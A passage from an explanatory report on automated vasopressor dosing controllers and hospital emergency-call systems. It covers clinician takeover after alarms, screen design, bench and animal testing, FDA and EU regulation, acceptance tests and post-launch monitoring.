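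| 0 | 66 | 0.50 | The dose reaches its ceiling and stays there |
| 4 | 66 | 0.50 | The last increase takes effect |
| 6 | 64 | 0.50 | The alarm sounds and the controller hands back |
| 7 | 63 | 0.50 | The nurse reaches the bed |
| 10 | 60 | 0.65 | After checking the lines and phoning a doctor, she raises the dose |
| 14 | 56, then 71 | 0.65 | The new dose takes effect |
| 19 | 66 | 0.65 | The patient's need has caught up, and pressure is about to fall below target again |

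For the first four minutes after the controller reaches its maximum dose, blood pressure still looks on target. The alarm sounds two minutes later. The nurse responds quickly, but her dose increase takes another four minutes to work, and MAP falls to 56 mmHg.

At minute 14, MAP has jumped to 71, and a nurse following the Danderyd rule would lower the dose because MAP is above 70. If she lowers it to 0.60, MAP will be 62 by minute 18 instead of 67. She knows only what has happened since the alarm, whereas a colleague who had titrated by hand since 5 a.m. would know that the patient needed more drug every minute.

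The syringe may also run out sooner than she expects. At a strength of 0.16 mg/ml, 4 ml of norepinephrine lasts 76 minutes at the dose the patient needed at 3 a.m., but only 14 minutes at 0.65 µg/kg/min. If the syringe holds only 4 ml when she raises the dose, it will be empty at minute 24, while she is trying to find out why the patient is getting worse.

### What the screen should show

The FDA recommends that a device leaving automatic mode tell the user why, how much drug it has given, how the vital signs have changed and how to resolve the problem. For the nurse in the example, this would mean the following:

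| What she needs to know | Why it matters | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the drug still running, and how fast? | A gap could make the pressure collapse | The pump's actual rate, in large figures |
| Why has the controller handed back? | A dose ceiling and a faulty sensor need different responses | One plain sentence, such as "Maximum dose reached, pressure still falling" |
| How fast has the dose been rising? | It shows that the patient is getting worse and how much more drug she may need | Six hours of dose and pressure on the same time scale |
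| Is the pressure reading real? | A false low reading could have driven the dose up | The pressure wave and a fresh arm-cuff reading |
| Which changes have yet to act? | She might otherwise raise or lower the dose twice | Marks on the dose curve for the last five minutes |
| How long will the syringe last? | She may have to change it during the emergency | Minutes left at the present rate |

A blocked line also produces a dose at its upper limit and falling blood pressure, so the clinician can't rule out a blockage from the screen alone and has to follow the tubing by hand. If she raised the dose first and then cleared the blockage, the patient would get the trapped drug as well as the higher dose.

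Before switching the controller back on, the clinician also has to enter what she has done. If she has started vasopressin, the same norepinephrine dose may now raise the pressure more than the controller is tuned for. The FDA recommends that the device prompt for this information before automatic control resumes.

### What the remedies cost

An earlier alarm would help most in this example. The table shows what happens if the nurse always needs four minutes from the alarm to the dose change:

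| Alarm sounds when | Minute | Extra drug takes effect | Lowest MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP falls below 65 | 6 | Minute 14 | 56 |
| Dose reaches the ceiling | 0 | Minute 8 | 62 |
| Dose reaches 80% of the ceiling | −10 | No gap, if a doctor raises the ceiling in time | 66 |

*Closed-Loop Control for Fluid Resuscitation* compares such a warning to an autopilot that alerts the pilot to take over. The principle is sound, but nobody seems to have tested where to set the threshold for norepinephrine. An early alarm doesn't delay treatment, but it goes off more often, because many patients will pass 0.40 and never reach 0.50. If three out of four level off in between, the nurse gets four alarms for each real handover, and she may start to ignore them.

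Raising the dose limit treats only the blood pressure. The ten minutes gained are better spent finding out why the patient needs so much of the drug.

A visible dose trend would have given still more warning without taking extra time. By 5 a.m., an hour before it reached the ceiling, the dose had passed 0.2, the level at which staff bring in a senior colleague under the Brighton guideline. However, the evidence that staff would look at the trend is poor. In the London simulation, doctors shown unsafe advice did not turn back to the patient's chart. A trend on a separate screen would probably do little good, so it belongs where the nurse already looks.

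Hospitals can also require nurses to check the dose. An hourly check of the current dose would show 0.22 at 5 a.m. and the ceiling at 6 a.m., which is too late. If nurses also had to write down the dose from several hours earlier, they would see at 5 a.m. that it had nearly doubled. But nurses easily start to complete such forms by rote. At Mott, they had to complete a second screening form after each sepsis alert, and the alert came back if they filled it in incorrectly.

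The checks during a takeover delay treatment when time is short. If the nurse in the example had raised the dose as soon as she reached the bed, without checking the lines or phoning anyone, MAP would have fallen to 59 mmHg instead of 56. Ruling out a blocked line seems worth the extra 3 mmHg drop. If the pressure were collapsing within seconds, she would have to treat first and check afterwards.

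Regular manual practice is the obvious answer to loss of skill. The blocked-line simulation suggests this practice should be hands-on, since most of the trainees who knew the procedure still got it wrong. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the FDA's draft guidance also favoured letting users experience automation failures during practice sessions to encourage critical thinking. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* proposes testing whether performance holds up when the AI guidance is removed, which would suit nurses as well as surgeons.

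The heart surgery trial suggests that if a nurse practised manual control on a real patient for half an hour, the patient's blood pressure would spend about three extra minutes below 65 mmHg. Practising on stable patients would be less risky, but the nurse would learn less about handling a crisis. Simulator training avoids the risk to patients but takes nurses away from the ward.

Asking a clinician to confirm every dose is the least workable form of supervision, though it sounds the safest. The controller in the heart surgery trial made 581 changes in two hours. At five seconds each, confirming them would take 48 minutes, and few clinicians would still be reading the doses by the end. Waiting for an answer also adds delay to the loop, so the controller would have to correct more gently to keep the pressure from swinging. Asking for confirmation only of large or unusual changes, as in the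 2008 septic shock trial, is more practical.

For an automatic code blue, a short chance to cancel would do much less harm, because thirty seconds is trivial next to the wait for the reading itself. But a cancel button would bring back the hesitation that the automatic call was meant to remove. The system could accept a cancellation only after a second reading comes back normal, so that a nurse could stop a false call but couldn't cancel a real one because she doubted it.

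### Who is responsible

Nurses and doctors in the studies that *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care* reviewed see alerts as an aid and the final decision as their responsibility. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* asks how anyone can take responsibility for a decision based on a model they don't fully understand. Doctors already prescribe drugs without fully understanding how they work, but they have evidence about when those drugs work and what harm they do. They could reasonably demand the same evidence for a dosing program.

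When a system only recommends a dose, a clinician decides whether to give it. If she had the time, information and authority to refuse, it is fair to hold her responsible for accepting. In a closed loop, nobody decides on each dose. The doctor is responsible for the target and ceiling she sets, and the nurse for how she responds to alarms. The manufacturer is responsible for what the device does between alarms and for whether the alarms come in time. The hospital decides how many patients the nurse has and whether she is trained to take over.

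In the example, the device gave no warning for six minutes, and the nurse then took four minutes to raise the dose. A different alarm setting would have helped the patient more than a faster nurse, so an investigator would do better to ask about the missing warning than about the nurse's delay. The nurse is easy to blame because she was the last person who could have prevented the fall in pressure.

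A nurse who refuses a correct dose is easier to blame than one who accepts a wrong dose, even if both patients are harmed. She went against the system under her own name, while the other nurse can say she followed it. If a hospital investigates only overrides, staff will learn that accepting doses is safer for them, which trains them in automation bias. The hospital should also review a sample of the doses that staff accepted.

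Such a review needs good records. The FDA recommends that devices log mode changes and each clinician intervention, and Felippe and colleagues want studies to document failures and overrides in a standard way. The log should also record what the screen showed at the time. Otherwise, an investigator who knows how the case ended will see a warning in the dose curve that may never have been on the nurse's screen.

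## Testing, approving and monitoring a system

A nurse at the bedside can catch only some of a controller's faults, so its developers have to find the rest earlier. They usually start with simulated patients and work towards real ones, because mistakes have more serious consequences at each stage.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated patients | Doses that swing or overshoot, across thousands of patients and settings | Faults that nobody put into the model |
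| Bench with a real monitor and pump | Delays, lost messages, inaccurate pumping | Effects on organs |
| Animals | Effects on the heart, blood flow and organs | Effects of human illness, other drugs and busy staff |
| Supervised use in patients | How well the controller holds pressure in real patients | What staff do when no investigator is watching |
| Wider use with monitoring | Rare faults and growing reliance on the machine | Whether patients do better, unless there is a comparison group |

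A simulated patient is a set of equations for calculating blood pressure from a dose. Its main advantage is that it can run far faster than a bench test, which runs in real time. A controller with five settings and four possible values for each has 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and trying each for half an hour on a bench would take 21 days.

Simulation can predict pressure control quite well. Joosten's team found that the controller kept real patients' MAP near target for about as much of the time as the earlier 250-case simulation had suggested. But a simulation without a real pump could not have predicted the lost pump connections.

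A controller can look better than it is if developers test it on the same mathematical model they used to design it. In its 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices, the FDA expects developers to use different models for design and testing, and to compare the test model with data not used to build it.

A bench test uses real hardware with a simulated patient. The FDA recommends measuring the pump's accuracy over periods no longer than the time between dose updates. The controller in the heart surgery trial updated the dose about every 12 seconds, so a pump that is accurate over an hour might still deliver the wrong amount between two updates.

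Researchers can deliberately cause shock in animals and take measurements that would be unacceptable in a patient, such as the flow readings from around the aorta in Sasaki's beagles. Supervised trials then show whether the control works in people, but they are usually too short to reveal rare faults. If a fault happens once in every 1,000 hours of use, it has about a 10% chance of appearing in a 100-hour study, but it would appear about every four days in a hospital running ten controllers day and night.

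### Ten controllers on the US Army's bench

The Army comparison of April 2026 shows that a bench test can reveal a lot, but its ranking could easily mislead. Lopez and colleagues started with data from ten anaesthetised pigs. The researchers had bled the pigs to a MAP of 35 mmHg, then raised norepinephrine in steps and recorded how pressure responded. The bench's valve imitates those responses. During each run, a pump removed 10 ml of fluid a minute and nothing replaced it.

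The five types of controller included PID and the two fuzzy designs. A fourth, the disturbance-rejecting controller, continuously estimates how strongly anything other than its own drug is moving the pressure, and adjusts the dose to cancel that effect. The fifth, the patient-following controller, is the one that waits for each dose to show its effect. The team scored a conservative and an aggressive version of each type:

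score = (instability + overshoot + undershoot + infusion) × (median error ÷ time within 5 mmHg of target)

The infusion term covers how much drug the controller gave and how sharply it changed the rate. Lower scores are better.

| Controller | Tuning | From 35 mmHg | From 45 mmHg | From 55 mmHg | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy, tuned by a neural network | Conservative | 1.29 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.67 |
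| Fuzzy, five rules | Conservative | 2.41 | 0.68 | 1.05 | 1.38 |
| Disturbance-rejecting | Conservative | 4.01 | 1.05 | 0.90 | 1.99 |
| Disturbance-rejecting | Aggressive | 4.56 | 2.47 | 5.84 | 4.29 |
| Fuzzy, tuned by a neural network | Aggressive | 1.81 | 1.82 | 9.96 | 4.53 |
| Patient-following | Aggressive | 11.36 | 7.33 | 5.04 | 7.91 |
| PID | Conservative | 27.60 | 6.13 | 0.83 | 11.52 |
| PID | Aggressive | 40.61 | 25.90 | 6.24 | 24.25 |
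| Patient-following | Conservative | 207.45 | 5.41 | 3.75 | 72.21 |
| Fuzzy, five rules | Aggressive | 1.23 | 227.08 | 1,833.27 | 687.19 |

Of the ten controllers, the aggressive five-rule controller ranked first at the lowest starting pressure, 35 mmHg, and last at the other two. Its time within 5 mmHg of target was 89% at 35 mmHg, but only 51% and 5% at the others. A developer who tested only the lowest starting pressure would have chosen this controller.

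The huge scores exaggerate the danger, because the formula multiplies one bad result by another. The researchers also divided each measure by the median for all ten controllers, so a score only compares a controller with the other nine, and a score of 0.67 doesn't show that the controller is safe.

The top three places are fairly reliable. When the researchers doubled or halved the weight of each part of the score, only fourth and fifth place ever swapped. But scores as close as 1.23 and 1.29 could easily change order in a second run.

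Lopez and colleagues conclude that conservative tuning is more reliable, and the conservative version did beat the aggressive one in four of the five pairs. But the best-performing controller, a conservative version, came within 10% of the target in less than four minutes, even from 35 mmHg, although conservative versions were intended to take 7 to 10 minutes. From 45 mmHg, it was slightly faster than its aggressive counterpart. The results therefore favour controllers that avoid overshoot more than controllers that act slowly.

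The ranking may not hold in patients. The valve raises pressure by restricting the flow, and the bench doesn't reproduce norepinephrine's effects on heart rate or cardiac output. A controller can therefore score well by holding pressure at 65 mmHg while the circulation steadily empties, when a real patient would need blood. The researchers had also tuned several of the controllers on this bench, so the test favoured designs that suited it.

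The controllers also set a pump speed in millilitres per minute, which assumes that the norepinephrine always has the strength used in the pigs. If a nurse loaded a solution twice as strong, every dose would double. This problem couldn't appear in the bench runs because they all used the same strength.

### What regulators ask for

Manufacturers can follow the FDA's guidance or use other methods that meet the legal requirements. The guidance recommends that they state how quickly the device reaches its target, how far it overshoots and how closely it then holds the target. They should then show that the device meets those figures in ordinary and worst-case conditions. If the instructions rely on a nurse to notice a danger and step in, the manufacturer should provide test results showing that this is adequate protection.

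The FDA also recommends following IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for developing closed-loop medical devices, or an equivalent method. Among other things, the standard covers how the device responds to disturbances, what it does after a fault, and what it records. Manufacturers set the performance figures for their own devices, so meeting the standard doesn't guarantee a particular time in target.

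Alerting software faces a different test in the United States. A 2016 law exempts decision-support programs from regulation as medical devices if they meet four conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The program must not analyse medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements. It must work from ordinary medical information, offer recommendations to a health professional, and let that person independently check the reasons for them.

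A single set of routine vital signs generally doesn't count as a pattern, but urgency also matters, because someone who must act within minutes has little time to check the reasons for an alert. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) lists two examples that the FDA regulates as devices. One detects sepsis from a patient's record and raises an alarm, and the other looks for deterioration in hourly heart rate and oxygen readings. By that reasoning, the Singapore call system would almost certainly be a device in the United States, even though it only compares single readings with fixed limits.

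The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 puts closed-loop treatment systems in class III, its highest risk class. Software that monitors vital signs falls in class IIb if a change in those signs could put the patient in immediate danger. Software that informs treatment decisions falls in class III if those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm. In both classes, an independent body must assess the product before it goes on sale. Software that uses machine learning may also have to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission proposed amendments to the device rules in December 2025, so these classes could change.

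### Why alerts have reached the market before controllers

No closed-loop vasopressor controller seems to be on sale in the United States in late 2026, although one could have been cleared without an announcement. One candidate comes from Perceptive Medical, a company Rinehart helped to found. MTEC's *Perceptive Medical*, a profile by a US medical technology consortium, reports that the FDA has granted the company a Breakthrough Device designation, which can speed up a review but doesn't permit sales. MTEC describes the vasopressor system as still in development. UCI Beall Applied Innovation, part of the University of California, Irvine, reports that Rinehart planned to run a clinical study before applying for approval. It also expected intense scrutiny because the device would fall in the highest US risk class.

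Alerting software has got further in the approval process. *Clew Medical receives FDA clearance for ICU device that predicts hemodynamic instability* (Boyle, 2021) describes a program that predicts unstable circulation in ICU patients eight hours ahead. In May 2026, Bayesian Health (2026) announced clearance for what it called the first continuous AI sepsis monitor. Both used the FDA's 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The manufacturer of the first norepinephrine controller may struggle to find an equivalent product.

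Staff also have time to question a wrong alert, whereas a wrong dose goes directly into the patient. Felippe and colleagues note that a useful dose of a vasopressor is close to a harmful one. They report that the cost of designing a safe controller and getting it approved has outweighed the likely profit. Most research systems also depend on custom links between particular monitors and pumps. The FDA expects manufacturers to track changes in other companies' parts, so a new version of the pump's software could require retesting.

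Hospitals have little reason so far to pay for a controller. Trials haven't shown that patients do better with one, and Felippe and colleagues found almost no data on whether controllers are worth their cost. The sepsis monitor may be easier to sell. Medical Device Network reported that its clearance could help it qualify for an extra payment from Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurers.

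### What published studies leave out

Felippe and colleagues also published a 12-item checklist for vasopressor studies. It covers the system from the sensor to the pump, as well as supervision, harm and the exact software settings. Researchers who use it report how often each failure happened, how long it lasted, how someone detected it and responded, and how long recovery took.

Joosten's team reported most of this for the eight lost connections in their study, but Felippe and colleagues find that studies generally report failures less thoroughly than pressure results. Papers often describe overrides, alarm handling and takeover times without giving figures, and they rarely measure how much training staff need. A study can therefore report that blood pressure was within target 95% of the time without showing how often a doctor had to step in to keep it there.

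Leaving out patients can also hide failures. The early caesarean study apparently left out the seven women whose system had to stop, mostly because of shivering. A hospital whose patients shiver more often would have more stoppages than the published figures indicate. Following the checklist would mean including those seven women in the report.

Many studies also don't report how many readings the software rejected or how long the whole loop took to respond. Without those figures, a hospital can't judge whether the same controller would work with its own monitors and pumps.

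The Army team published every result in the table above, but outsiders need a formal research agreement to get the tuned controller settings, so other researchers can't easily check the winning controller on another bench. Sasaki's team, by contrast, published the full rule for its beagle controller.

### An acceptance test for a hospital

A hospital should test for these failures itself before using a system on patients, because published studies leave out so much. Staff can connect the controller to a device that simulates an arterial pressure signal and let the pump run into a measuring container. For the call system, they can create test patients in the electronic record. The limits below are examples, and each hospital would need to set its own.

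| Fault | How to create it | Example of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Lost signal | Unplug the pressure cable during steady control | Alarm within 10 seconds; dose stays within 10% of its recent average |
| False low reading | Send a MAP of 50 mmHg with a flattened pressure wave | Alarm within 30 seconds; extra drug over five minutes equals no more than one minute's worth at the old dose |
| Empty syringe | Let the syringe run out, hold the simulated pressure 20 mmHg low for two minutes, then replace it | Warning 15 minutes beforehand; dose no more than 20% above its old level once pressure returns to target |
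| Network failure | Cut the link between controller and pump; separately, shut down the server that forwards emergency calls | Pump sounds its own alarm within 10 seconds; ward learns within 60 seconds that the call failed and reaches the team by another route |
| Two emergencies at once | Confirm dangerous readings for test patients on two wards within five seconds | Two teams acknowledge two different beds within 30 seconds |
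| Wrong suppression order | Leave an old order active for a test patient, then confirm a systolic pressure of 60 mmHg | Bedside alarm sounds; screen shows that automatic calls are off, who ordered this and when; the code-blue button still works |

A controller could pass the false-reading test by ignoring every fall in pressure. Staff should therefore repeat the test using a fall with a normal pressure wave, and check that the controller raises the dose within a minute. The drug limit leaves some room for error, since a 20% increase for five minutes adds the amount given in one minute at the original rate.

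The empty-syringe test also checks for wind-up. The controller in the earlier example of a blocked line would fail it, because two minutes without drug left the stored dose 58% too high.

The Singapore alarm server checks its mailbox every ten seconds, so it will often find two calls sent five seconds apart in the same check. If the software read only the newest message, one patient would get no team. A hospital should test for this by sending two such calls. If it uses dose controllers, it should also make two of them hand control back to the same nurse at once and time how long the second patient waits. If the wait is too long, the hospital needs more staff or fewer controllers per nurse.

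Software can't detect that a doctor has left the wrong suppression order in place, so the last test checks whether a nurse can see the order and call for help anyway. Staff should also test the opposite mistake, a missing order for a dying patient, and check that the team learns the patient's wishes before starting resuscitation.

Passing one test says little about how often a system fails. After 20 passes in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, and it takes 299 passes in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. A hospital can run that many tests of cables and servers by automating them. It can't repeat the tests of staff nearly as often, so it should run some of them at night with the usual number of nurses on duty.

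### Watching the system after launch

Besides the automatic self-tests, the Singapore hospital makes test calls every day. According to HIMSS, weekly reports list every activation and summarise the team's acknowledgements, and quarterly reports go to the hospital's medical board. Staff check the system again after planned maintenance and investigate each unplanned outage.

If a year of daily test calls produced no failures, the failure rate would be below about 0.8%, with 95% confidence. That limit applies only to the conditions tested, so the calls should come from different wards at different hours. Calls made from the same ward at 9 a.m. every day would not detect a corridor elsewhere where the wireless signal drops out.

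For a dosing controller, the hospital can count overrides per 100 hours of use. A rising rate may mean that the controller is performing worse or that staff are using it on sicker patients. A falling rate is harder to interpret, because either the controller has improved or staff have stopped checking it. The count is useful only if the hospital also records the reason for each override.

The team can record a false emergency call as soon as it reaches the bed, but a missed call leaves no entry in the log. To find missed calls, the hospital has to start from the patients who collapsed. For every arrest on a ward and every unplanned move to intensive care, a reviewer can look back over the previous 24 hours:

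| What the reviewer finds | Likely remedy |
|---|---|
| A reading crossed a limit, but no call went out | Repair the software or correct the suppression order |
| Readings were abnormal but never crossed a limit | Reconsider the limits |
| Nobody took a reading in the hours before the collapse | Check patients more often |
| The call went out, but the patient still collapsed | Review how quickly the team came and what it did |

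Ng Teng Fong has about 35 arrests a year, so a reviewer would need to examine only about three a month, plus the transfers to intensive care.

Gradual changes are easier to miss. Suppose a warning score normally produces 10 alerts a day, and the rate slowly rises to 13. The weekly total would then be about 91 instead of 70. If alerts occur independently, chance alone could occasionally push a normal week to about 95, so one week at the higher rate wouldn't stand out. Over four weeks, the total would be about 364 instead of 280, well above the roughly 330 that chance could explain. A hospital that looked only at weekly totals could miss the change for months.

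The extra alerts may come from sicker patients, a new way of recording vital signs or a software update. The hospital can check for a software change by keeping a fixed set of old patient records and running them through the program after every update. If the records get different scores, the software has changed, and the hospital should repeat the acceptance test before relying on it again. If the scores are the same, the cause is a change in the patients or in how staff record their condition, and the alert threshold may need adjusting.
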